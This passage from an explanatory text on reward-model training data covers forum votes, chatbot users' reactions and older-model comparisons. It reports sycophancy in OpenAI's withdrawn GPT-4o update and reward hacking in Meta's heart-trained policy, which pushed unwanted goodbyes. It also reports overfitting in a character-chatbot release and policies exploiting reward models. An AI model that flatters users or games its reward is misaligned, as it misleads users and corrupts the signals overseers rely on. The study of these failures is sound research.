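Surprisingly, a model trained on the mathematics board's votes on proofs and equations predicted what chatbot users like about as well as a model trained on votes from the whole network. A model trained only on the smaller boards, without programming or mathematics, also did about as well, so the match probably isn't due to the large amount of mathematics in the whole network.

Wang and colleagues go too far in concluding that human preferences don't depend on the subject. Reddit and Quora users cover a vast range of subjects, yet the model learned less from their votes. It seems more likely that voters across StackExchange share habits, such as rewarding correct answers that address the question, and that these habits matter more than the topic.

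This also helps explain why the Stanford researchers expected poor transfer between Reddit communities. Their cooking community supplied about 46,000 training pairs, compared with 800,000 here, and its members may vote quite differently from car enthusiasts. Predicting another community's votes also requires knowing that community's tastes, whereas many pairs in Wang's tests contain one plainly wrong answer.

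### What more votes improved

For the main experiment, the team collected about 15 million StackExchange pairs and trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on them for one pass. They measured the Bradley–Terry loss on 12 test sets throughout training.

Some tests contain answers that look good but have a planted factual error or go off topic. All three models' loss on these tests fell steadily as they were trained on more votes. Other tests contain correct and incorrect answers to problems in mathematics, programming and science. The smallest model didn't improve on any of these tests, the middle one improved on a few but got worse on some of the hardest, and the largest improved on every test. Recognising a correct answer to a hard problem probably requires some ability to solve it, and models can't get that ability from votes alone.

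Training on more votes soon stopped improving predictions of people's subjective preferences, and in some cases the loss rose. This was true of choices by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, of trained annotators' ratings in the HelpSteer2 dataset, and of labels from GPT-4. The 72-billion-parameter model was not noticeably better on these tests than the one with 7 billion.

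### How much of the gap is style

Wang and colleagues suggest that subjective labels depend partly on style. StackExchange voters also somewhat favour longer answers, and early in training the models exaggerated this preference. They correctly predicted 82% of the pairs in which the longer answer had won but only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. With more training, the second figure rose while the first held steady, so the models relied less on length. If chatbot users like long, heavily formatted answers, a model that stops relying on length will agree with them less.

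To test this, the researchers measured each answer's length and counted its lists, headings and bold passages. They then predicted each label from

α × (difference in reward score) + β × (difference in style),

where β stands for four weights, one per feature. They chose the weights that best fitted each group's labels, and compared the result with a version that ignored style. If a group rewards style, including it should reduce the loss. If the group doesn't, including it should change very little.

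Including style made a large difference for the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 labels, and the difference grew with training, as expected from the explanation. It also put the 72-billion-parameter model ahead of the 7-billion-parameter one on the human labels, though not on the GPT-4 labels, which suggests that leaving style out had obscured some of the benefit of a larger model.

Style doesn't explain why more votes didn't help. Even with style included, the loss didn't fall as training continued. The trained annotators' labels are the clearest evidence, because including style hardly affected them, yet agreement with them didn't improve with more votes either. Wang and colleagues leave the cause open but suspect that forum voters and the other raters also disagree about qualities the study didn't measure.

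Another experiment supports both parts of this explanation. The researchers had a policy write 256 answers to each prompt and used the reward models to pick the best. As training progressed, the chosen answers got shorter. On Arena Hard, a test whose language-model judge is told to value concise answers, the results improved until about 10 million pairs. On Alpaca Eval, whose judge picks the best answer "from a human perspective", the larger model did best after only 600,000 pairs.

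Groups of people prefer different things, so no reward model can agree fully with all of them. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared several collections of human labels and found that Chatbot Arena users, unlike the raters in the other collections, did not appear to favour polite answers. Their votes also did little to encourage less harmful answers.

Some of the disagreement is rater error. In one case, a Chatbot Arena user preferred a false proof that if a divides b and c divides d, then a + c divides b + d. The losing answer gave a counterexample: 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13. The vote-trained model scored the counterexample higher. Wang and colleagues picked this case by hand, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

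### How many labels the votes save

The last experiments return to the question from 2021, whether votes reduce the need for other labels. The researchers fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on three datasets of very different sizes, with and without training on votes first. Each cell gives the accuracy without votes and then with them, after allowing for style:

| Test | 7,000 labels | 100,000 labels | 800,000 labels |
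|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics answers | 69.9% → 77.2% | 72.8% → 78.2% | 79.4% → 83.0% |
| Programming answers | 60.8% → 69.3% | 67.3% → 70.2% | 72.2% → 73.5% |
| Misleadingly good answers | 83.1% → 89.8% | 87.3% → 88.1% | 87.9% → 87.5% |
| Chatbot users' choices | 64.8% → 66.7% | 65.1% → 66.9% | 68.1% → 68.9% |
| Harmlessness | 69.4% → 70.3% | 69.6% → 68.4% | 60.5% → 60.0% |

The votes helped most where purpose-made labels were scarce. On five tests of correct against incorrect answers, including the mathematics one here, the model with votes and 7,000 labels beat the model with 100,000 labels and no votes, but it always scored below the model with 800,000. This suggests that votes can replace tens of thousands of labels, although the datasets differ in more than size. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) points out that GPT-4, rather than people, labelled the dataset that the 100,000 pairs come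 from.

Votes could entirely replace purpose-made labels for training a model to spot answers that are well written but wrong or off the point. Before any fine-tuning, the vote-trained model was right about 90% of the time on the test of such answers, at least as often as any fine-tuned version in the table. Fine-tuning on the two larger datasets seems to have undone a little of what the model had learned from votes.

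Forum votes did not replace labels for taste or safety. They added less than two points to accuracy in predicting chatbot users' choices, while increasing the number of labels from 7,000 to 800,000 added more than three. They made no consistent difference on harmlessness, perhaps because forum members seldom have to decide whether to refuse a dangerous request. *HelpSteer2-Preference* describes collections of forum votes as less useful for modelling general preferences, and the results on these two tests are largely consistent with that view.

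The benefit carried over to training a policy. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two reward models on Alibaba's own labels, one of which had first been trained on votes, and used each to train a 32-billion-parameter policy. The policy trained with the vote-trained reward model scored higher on programming (64.5 versus 56.6) and creative writing (78.1 versus 73.5), but only slightly higher on open questions (71.4 versus 70.3). Alibaba's tests follow the method of Arena Hard, whose judge gives higher scores to concise answers, as the vote-trained models do, so human readers might see a smaller improvement.

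Votes are therefore most useful for judging correctness, where developers also have the most alternatives. Wang and colleagues note that programs can now check many answers in mathematics and programming, and that searches can check many facts. Developers still depend on reward models for subjective qualities, where the researchers expect better annotation to help more than additional votes.

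## Chatbot users' reactions used as rewards

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. OpenAI had trained the update partly on a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Such labels come from *deployment data*, the inputs and behaviour that arise when a system is in real use. Users are rating a chatbot's answers to their own questions, so the labelled examples resemble what the reward model will score more closely than human forum posts do. But, as on a forum, nobody tells them what criteria to use. One user may give a thumbs-up because an answer was correct, and another because it was comforting.

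### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model complimented users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. (*Sycophancy* means telling people what they want to hear.) OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday, April 25, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

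OpenAI puts only part of the blame on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update combined several changes, including the new reward based on those ratings, better use of ChatGPT's memory of each user, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

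Changes can combine in this way even if none of them does visible harm alone. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.4 points in favour of the flattering answer. The honest answer still leads by 0.6 after any one change, but it trails by 0.2 after all three, so training begins to favour flattery.

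OpenAI missed the problem before launch partly because its checks relied on the same kind of label. In a small trial, it compared the models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, and users seemed to like the new one. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well on such a test, much as translation systems that used COMET scored well on COMET. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it based on the trial results.

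OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says OpenAI will give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That aim is sensible, but long-term satisfaction is harder to tie to a particular answer than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because whether someone is still satisfied a month later depends on hundreds of answers and on much else.

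Other human labels can also reward agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt in a set where the user held a misconception. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Not all users object to sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports serious concern about it in about 9.5% of the user discussions studied, while some users welcomed it and compared it to a therapist's technique. A thumbs-up from one of these users accurately records what that person liked, so filtering out careless clicks would not remove it.

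### One heart per thousand messages

In Meta's paper *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the "Love" reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can leave on a response. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to estimate, from up to ten turns of conversation, the probability that the latest response would get a heart.

Only about 0.1% of responses get a heart from users. To give the model more examples, the researchers built a training set of a million responses, 10% of which had hearts. Collecting those 100,000 hearts would take about 100 million messages, which is more traffic than most developers have.

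The resampling changes what the model's scores mean. The odds of a heart are p / (1 − p), where p is its probability. In real traffic they are 0.001 / 0.999, or about 0.001, and in the training set they are 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.111. Resampling therefore multiplied the odds by 111. If the researchers sampled the responses without hearts evenly, a score of s corresponds to a real probability of

s / (s + 111 × (1 − s)).

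A score of 0.5 thus means that about 0.9% of such responses would get a heart in real traffic. The conversion keeps the scores in the same order but changes the spacing between them. Scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 correspond to 0.1%, 0.9% and 7.5%, so raising the score from 0.5 to 0.9 adds about eight times as many hearts as raising it from 0.1 to 0.5. A policy rewarded with the raw scores would gain equally from either increase.

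On 5,000 later conversations, the reward model scored a random response with a heart above a random one without 85% of the time. Some of this accuracy may have come from recognising the type of conversation rather than judging the response. Hearts are concentrated in emotional chats, recommendations and personal writing, and people often leave one as they say goodbye. A model could score well by detecting these situations, but that would not help it choose between two responses to the same message.

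A second test rules out that shortcut. The researchers took ten versions of Meta's chatbot, none of them trained directly for hearts, and had each answer the same 10,000 prompts. They compared the reward model's average score for each version with the change in the rate of hearts when Meta had tested that version on users. The correlation was 0.95. The reward model was therefore very good at predicting which new version would attract more hearts, at least when no version had been trained to score well on it.

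Reactions also don't come in pairs, since each user normally sees one response. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters with the helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. They kept one reply at random from each pair, marked it as accepted or rejected, and trained a reward model with binary cross-entropy. It was only about 3% less accurate at ranking replies than a model trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew. The lack of pairs therefore seems to be a minor handicap. (The crowdworkers had all answered one stated question, so the test doesn't show the effect of having none.)

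### More hearts and more goodbyes

The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter policy. All three had a reward for helpfulness with a weight of 0.7 and one for safety with a weight of 0.3, both based on annotators' labels. The versions differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. Meta tried each on at least a million user prompts:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Wrongful refusals | Responses with "bye" |
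|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

The rise in hearts is real but small in absolute terms. Per million prompts, users left about 1,280 hearts with the highest weight and 1,097 with the lower one, up from 1,000. The 95% confidence intervals are about 19% to 37% for the larger rise and 1% to 19% for the smaller. These intervals assume that prompts are independent, so they are somewhat too narrow if a few users left many of the hearts.

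The helpfulness scores come from a Bradley–Terry model and have no fixed zero point, so the 4% and 16% losses in helpfulness that Han and colleagues report mean little. Differences between scores can be interpreted. With the lower weight, the gap of 0.07 corresponds to a predicted 52% chance that people would prefer the original policy's response, which is almost no loss. With the higher weight, the gap of 0.25 corresponds to a 56% chance, a modest loss. Safety violations rose by more than a percentage point with either weight. The reward model for hearts sometimes penalised proper refusals, since people seldom give a heart to a refusal, and filtering the training data hardly changed this. The researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

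The policy with the highest weight also learned to end conversations that users did not want to end. It overused phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and in one case kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both policies trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, because people who are happy with a conversation often leave a heart at the end. In a clear case of reward hacking, the policy reproduced the goodbye without the satisfying conversation that had led users to leave a heart.

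The goodbyes explain little of the 28% increase in hearts. If responses with "bye" remained twice as likely to get a heart, their increase from 0.72% to 2.8% of responses would raise the total by only about 2%. Most of the rest probably came from tone. Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model was poor at telling factual responses from false ones, and the researchers considered it useful only for tone and style.

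It isn't clear that users were better off. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave hearts to a larger share of responses on their first day were more likely to be active the following week. A share 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. But the strongest training raised the share by only 0.028 percentage points. Even if giving hearts caused users to stay, an increase that small would be expected to raise the odds by only about 0.02%. The researchers caution that long-term outcomes such as retention are much harder to model than hearts.

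### What silence means

In Meta's training set, every response without a heart counted as a "no". Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, explain why this is a mistake. A reaction requires two things, that the user liked the response and that the user bothered to react:

reaction = liked × acted, where each is 0 or 1.

People often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy a good reply in a casual chat. Suppose users like 80% of both, and react to 10% of the factual answers they like and 1% of the chat replies they like. Then 8% of the factual answers and 0.8% of the chat replies get a reaction. A model trained to count silence as dislike will rate the factual answers ten times as high.

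The proposed correction trains one network to estimate p, the chance that the user liked the response, and another to estimate t, the chance that the user would act. If a user stayed silent, the chance that the user nevertheless liked the response is then

p(1 − t) / (1 − pt),

which is 78% for the factual answers in the example and 80% for the chat replies. Training counts each silent response as positive to that extent.

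Reactions reveal only the chance that a user likes a reply multiplied by the chance that a user who likes it reacts. A reaction rate of 0.8% could come from users who like 80% of replies and react to 1% of those, or from users who like 8% and react to 10% of those. Wang and colleagues prove that their correction is unbiased if the estimated chances are right, but the data alone can't guarantee that they are. Their experiments used reactions simulated from datasets with explicit ratings. A fairer test would be to ask a sample of silent users what they thought.

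### A failed release at Meta

Another group at Meta tried several kinds of reaction over a longer period and eventually limited their use. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The goal was engagement, measured by how regularly people used the characters and how much active users used them. The main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two responses. Other models predicted whether a user would leave a heart or a thumb, write feedback, or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

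Version 12, released in November 2024, was the clearest failure. The researchers had checked each version by counting how often a reward model preferred its responses to the previous version's. They did this separately for prompts from the public and for internal ones, which came from contractors and specialists who were testing the model. These are the results for version 12 and its neighbours:

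| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Change in use by active users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +5.0% |

Nie and colleagues conclude that version 12 had overfitted to the user traffic used to train the reward model, and that training had pushed it into responses the reward model could not judge reliably. A second reward model, which compares two responses directly, did not reveal the problem either, since it also picked version 12 in 66.8% of cases on user traffic.

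They now aim to keep win rates below 65%. Judging by their figures, the level seems to matter less than the gap between user traffic and internal traffic. Versions 11 and 14 exceeded 65% on user traffic and were successful, but of the five versions in the table, only version 12 did worse than its predecessor on internal traffic. A second set of prompts from a different source therefore gave the more useful warning, even though those prompts were less like real use.

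### Four biases in reactions

Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting in general rather than to reactions alone, but they cite it as one reason not to use reactions directly as rewards. Their other reason is that they found four biases in the models that predict reactions.

One problem with using these reactions as rewards has been called *delayed feedback*. Suppose someone asks for a recipe, and the chatbot asks about allergies. The user answers without reacting to the question, then gives the recipe a thumbs-up. A model trained on these labels learns to rate long answers above clarifying questions, even though the question may have made the recipe good. The drop in follow-up questions in the Love study fits this pattern.

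*Ending bias* causes the goodbyes. People tend to leave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "have a good night" are common. Nie and colleagues liken this to ChatGPT's sycophancy. The two differ somewhat, since a policy can learn to say goodnight without learning to endorse a user's bad idea, and a filter for farewells would not catch such endorsements.

The third bias, *inconsistent ratios*, arises because the ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses. If romantic role-play gets nine thumbs-ups for every thumbs-down and image generation gets three for every two thumbs-downs, a model can predict reactions fairly well just by recognising the activity. Finally, *confounding context* means that the model pays too much attention to the user's mood in earlier turns. Someone who has enjoyed the whole conversation may react positively to a mediocre last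 reply.

Like the head start of early forum answers, these biases don't average out with more data. The last two are less harmful when a model compares responses to the same message, because the activity and earlier turns are identical. Delayed feedback and ending bias can still distort the comparison, because they concern the response itself.

Meta solved this by using reactions only to choose training examples. Existing models write several responses to a user's message, and a reward model scores them. The best response joins the training set if it passes a threshold, and the next version learns to imitate it. The ranking also uses predictions of two reactions, a thumbs-up and a continued conversation, but the final version left out the heart. As with translation metrics, using the scores only for selection gives the policy less opportunity to exploit their errors.

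However, selection can be applied to different degrees. The Love study also trained its policy on the best of four sampled responses, but it repeated this for about 10,000 steps as the policy changed, so each step could reinforce the goodbyes learned in the previous one. Nie and colleagues rebuild their selected examples only once per version, with user trials between versions.

### How long the match with deployment lasts

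Labels from deployment represent the inputs a model receives only for a while. *CharacterFlywheel* measured this directly, using annotators' labels rather than users' reactions. A reward model trained on labels up to September 2024 matched 72.5% of the annotators' choices in the September batch but only 57.2% in the October batch. After it was also trained on October's labels, it matched 72.1% of October's choices. The annotators' instructions had hardly changed, so most of the drop probably came from changes in the conversations.

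Those figures are for logged conversations that annotators read afterwards. Labels were harder to predict when annotators chatted with a character themselves and judged its replies during the chat. The last reward model agreed with 74.6% of choices on logged conversations and 65.0% on live ones.

Fresh prompts also help when training the policy. In one trial, Meta trained the same model on prompts from users' conversations with either its latest version or earlier versions. The fresh prompts led to 10.6% more use by active users. Each prompt includes the conversation so far, so it also contains examples of the older model's habits. When the researchers hid all emojis from the reward model, the policy's average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, apparently because the policy was copying earlier turns.

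### Reading the user's next message

A user's next message can contain more information than a heart reaction. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for feedback in WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. This consent was more explicit than what most chatbots obtain. Users complain when something is wrong and otherwise move on to the next request. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, a language model classified 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive.

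For the full dataset, the same language model sorted the messages into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, defaulting to neutral whenever the evidence was weak. Peng and colleagues then recovered about 12,000 positive examples from the neutral ones by looking for responses within two turns of praise on the same topic. They discarded the remaining neutral messages, which left 186,000 labels on a scale from 1 to 4.

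Their reward model, WildReward, learns by answering three yes/no questions about each response, namely whether its label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss is the binary cross-entropy summed over the three, and the score is

1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3).

Probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6, which a developer can compare with scores for other prompts.

WildReward did surprisingly well against models trained on ordinary preference pairs. The hard part of RM-Bench tests whether a model picks the better answer when style and length point the other way:

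| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench, hard | People's choices | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildReward, 8B | 86.0% | 69.7% | 62.5% | 65.6% |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 90.4% | 55.8% | 60.6% | 60.6% |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 95.1% | 54.0% | 64.2% | 64.4% |

Peng and colleagues attribute WildReward's lead to users' complaints about long answers that are wrong. Some of the lead may instead come from Qwen3, the newer language model they built WildReward on. As with forum votes, the gains are clearest in judging correctness. Even with labels from chatbot users, WildReward was no better than the 70B model at predicting which answers people choose.

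WildReward also helped train other models. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved from an average of 58.1 to 62.6 on six benchmarks when trained on pairs that WildReward picked from the Llama model's latest responses, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM picked the pairs. When WildReward picked the pairs only once, from the original model's responses, the average rose to just 58.6. The researchers did not use WildReward for full reinforcement learning, where a policy would have had more opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors.

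Users sometimes complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request. The researchers found and corrected 572 labels based on such complaints, about 0.3% of the data. With the correction, the smaller version of WildReward preferred a proper refusal in 90.4% of test cases, compared with only 28.5% without it. Refusals are rare in WildChat, so much of what the model learned about them probably came from these few labels.

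The correction also lowered accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful answer should score higher, from 97.0% to 72.0%. The average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless requests still rose from 63% to 81%. The uncorrected model had learned to score answers above refusals almost every time, while the corrected one sometimes scored a refusal higher for no reason.

### One reply, several possible labels

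Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had found the same kind of feedback much less reliable. They studied conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS, which was collected on Chatbot Arena. In both, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS they were also of lower quality, and many came from people who were trying to get a chatbot to break its rules and praised it when it did. Treating that praise as a sign of a good response would reward behaviour that safety training tries to prevent.

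They also trained models directly on the feedback, encouraging responses that users had praised and discouraging those that users had complained about. With feedback from WildChat, the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna hardly changed on MT-Bench's short questions (6.09 to 6.15) and got worse on WildBench's longer, harder ones (26.0 to 24.3). Mistral, which started out weaker, improved on both.

Using the content of complaints had mixed results too. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to the original questions, either with or without seeing the user's complaint, and the researchers trained models to imitate these answers. On WildChat data, training on answers written with the complaint rather than without it raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score from 6.38 to 6.86 but lowered its WildBench score from 28.0 to 23.4. One explanation they offer is that the complaints teach a model to guess at unstated wishes,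 which helps with vague questions but distracts when the instructions are already clear.

The two studies are less contradictory than they look. Liu and colleagues trained policies on the feedback without a reward model, and their detector, GPT-4o-mini, was weak. On fully annotated conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback. Peng and colleagues used a stronger classifier and discarded uncertain cases.

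They also disagree about what counts as feedback. Liu and colleagues annotated 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 messages that followed the chatbot's first answer, while Peng and colleagues' classifier found it in only 18% of follow-ups. Suppose a user replies to an explanation by asking for more detail. Liu and colleagues count this as negative feedback if the explanation should already have included the detail. Peng and colleagues may count it as positive engagement, and Meta, which models whether conversations continue, counts any reply within ten minutes as a good sign. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) sets stricter rules for interpreting users' replies to coding agents. A reply is positive only if the user clearly accepts the result or builds on something specific in it, such as a function that the agent wrote, so "Okay, next step" is neutral.

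The user answered none of these questions. The developer chooses one afterwards, and a language model answers it on the user's behalf, so the resulting labels are only partly human judgments. Asking a few hundred users directly whether a response had helped them would show which question produces labels closest to their own answers.

### Filtering out careless users

Some chatbots do ask a question, by occasionally showing two responses and letting the user pick the better one. Many people will click on either just to continue. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to find them without checking any answers. The chatbot takes the two responses from different models, one of which is known to be better on average. If attentive people prefer the better model's response with probability μ, a particular user will choose it with probability

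1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2),

where η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicks to 1 for full attention. With μ at 0.74, a user with an η of 0.98 would choose the better model about 37 times in 50, and one with an η of 0.2 about 27 times. Chance alone can move either count by three or four, so the method needs dozens of choices from each user.

In four experiments, Cai and Li removed the 20% of users who seemed least attentive and trained a model on the remaining choices. Filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the untrained model by 1 to 6 percentage points. When both responses came from the same model, filtering made no difference, as the formula predicts. The users were simulated. A reward model made the attentive choices, and the careless choices were random. Real users also differ in taste, and a careful user who consistently prefers the weaker model's shorter answers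 would look like someone who wasn't reading.

The filter addresses random clicks, which a large dataset already partly averages out. It would not have prevented the problems with GPT-4o or the Love reaction, because people who like flattery or leave a heart when they say goodbye can still be attentive. If most users prefer the more flattering of two models, the method will even treat a preference for flattery as a sign of attention.

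## Comparisons of an older model's outputs used to train a newer one

When a developer starts training a new chatbot, annotators have often already compared hundreds of thousands of the old one's answers. Their instructions still apply, so their labels record the judgment the developer wants. Only the chatbot has changed, so any accuracy lost by a reward model trained on these labels should come from differences between the old and new chatbots' answers.

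That loss can still be large, because a reward model learns whatever separated good answers from bad ones in its training data. Suppose the old chatbot often stopped halfway through a hard problem. Annotators preferred the complete answers, which were longer, so the reward model learned to favour length. The new chatbot always finishes, so when it gives a long and a short answer to the same question, the extra length is mostly padding, but the reward model still scores the long one higher. More labels on the old answers wouldn't correct this because, as Ackermann and colleagues showed, they only improve the fit to the old chatbot's answers.

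### Fresh labels every week

Meta collected new comparisons throughout the development of *Llama 2* (2023), a family of open language models. It explained that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if it never trains on the latest chat model's responses. Annotators wrote prompts, chose between responses from two variants of the chat model, and delivered their comparisons in weekly batches. Meta used these to improve its reward models, trained a better chat model on their scores, and had annotators compare that model's responses before the next round of tuning. By the end, Meta had 1.4 million comparisons and had trained five successive versions with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

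Many developers now work on the principle that the best preference data come from the most recent checkpoints of the model in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as an important assumption in the field.

*Llama 2* doesn't give a figure for how quickly accuracy would have fallen without fresh labels. Nie and colleagues later measured a sharp drop within a month on Meta's character chatbots, which suggests that the decline can be very quick, although users' conversations were changing there as well as the model.

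Meta trained Llama 2's final helpfulness reward model on every batch of helpfulness labels, including the earliest, mixed in roughly equal parts with safety labels and public datasets. The public datasets held another 1.5 million comparisons, over a million of them from StackExchange, and none involved Llama 2's responses. Meta started with these datasets before its own labels arrived, and kept them because they did no visible harm and might make the reward model harder to exploit.

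The final helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 63.2% of held-out helpfulness comparisons. Agreement ranged from 80.7% where annotators had called one response significantly better to 54.7% where they saw almost no difference. This makes ageing harder to measure, because if a chatbot improves until both of its answers are usually good, annotators will see little difference in more of the comparisons, and the reward model's accuracy will fall even if it judges as well as before.

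Meta did run into trouble when it discarded old responses, though not old labels. It trained each early version of its model to imitate only the best-scoring responses of the version before it. The third version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming lines in poems. Meta then added top responses from all earlier versions and says this solved the problem, but it published no figures.

### Shifted prompts and shifted responses

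LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, measured separately how changes in prompts and changes in responses affect a reward model. They took a public reward model trained on comparisons of English summaries and machine-translated the source texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

They also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a reward model gives the preferred summary a probability of 0.8 in 100 comparisons, it should be right in about 80 of them. To compute the calibration error, the researchers sorted the predictions into ten groups by confidence and took a weighted average of the gaps:

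calibration error = Σ (share of predictions in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|

| Text to summarise | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries lowered accuracy more than three times as much as translating the texts did, and it made the model's confidence less trustworthy. This is a problem for a developer with old labels, because a new policy changes the responses but not the prompts.

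In a second experiment, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, which let them control the size of the shift. When they altered a modest share of the words in the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model was overconfident. When they altered many more, confidence also fell sharply, and calibration became better than on the original summaries. A reward model's confidence may therefore be a less reliable sign of error when a policy has changed a little than when it writes nonsense. Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than the researchers had expected, apparently because the model scored the summaries with little reference to the source text.

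Neither experiment involved a newer policy. A new chatbot rarely switches to French, and the researchers say that random word changes don't represent any real shift. A bad translation may also have changed which summary was better. The figures show which side of the input matters more, at least for this model, but they can't be used to predict the loss from one model generation to the next.

LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar inputs from the reward scores alone, with a formula from image classification:

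unfamiliarity = −log(e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The measure treats a pair as unlike the training data when the reward model gives both responses low scores. It had a 73% chance of ranking a pair of translated summaries as less familiar than an English pair. It would probably do worse on responses from a policy trained against the reward model, because such training raises the scores, and the measure would class responses that exploit the reward model as especially familiar.

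### Keeping, sampling or replacing earlier labels

A developer who collects labels in rounds has to decide what to do with the earlier ones. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared three options. Human labels for so many runs would have been too expensive, so they used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the annotator and treated its scores as the truth.

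The researchers ran four rounds. In each, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the large model labelled the pairs. The researchers trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on the labels, then used its scores to train a 410-million-parameter policy for 6,000 steps. By the fourth round, a developer who keeps every label has 4,000, while one who uses only the newest labels, or a sample drawn equally from all four rounds, has 1,000.

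Keeping all the labels worked best, and sampling from all rounds was slightly better than using only the newest labels. All three methods did much better than a single round. The first round's policy had a true score below zero once it had moved about 200 nats from its starting model (a nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural), while the fourth-round policies still had positive scores at that distance.

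Keeping every label also meant training on four times as many, and Wolf and colleagues attribute much of that approach's lead to the larger quantity. Comparing sampling with replacing shows the effect of label age more clearly, because both used the same number of labels. About three-quarters of the sampled labels concerned earlier policies, yet they were at least as useful as the same number of new ones.

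The design probably favoured the old labels. In these runs, the researchers restarted the policy from the same initial model every round, so during training each policy again produced the kind of responses that the first labels covered. When they instead continued training the previous round's policy, using sampled labels, it never recovered from the damage of the second round, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. They think the policy had lost too much variety to keep learning, so the old labels may still have been helping. The run shows that a better reward model can fail to rescue a policy that has already learned to exploit a worse one.

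Saving the old reward models was a poor substitute for saving the labels. Averaging the scores or parameters of all four rounds' models gave about the same result as using the newest model alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, however, combining the scores came close to the result from keeping all the labels, though it required running every model during training.

The gains faded after the third round, and some exploitation of the reward model remained after the fourth. Further rounds might not remove it. Ideally, repeated retraining would reach a reward model that stays the same when retrained on responses from the policy it produced. The known proof that this happens requires that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's responses. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that, since a small change in the reward model can change which answer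 scores highest, and so change the responses a lot.

Rounds can also be very short. The system in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates between updating the reward model and the policy, using batches of 64 prompts with simulated choices. This approach performed better than training on a fixed set of labels.

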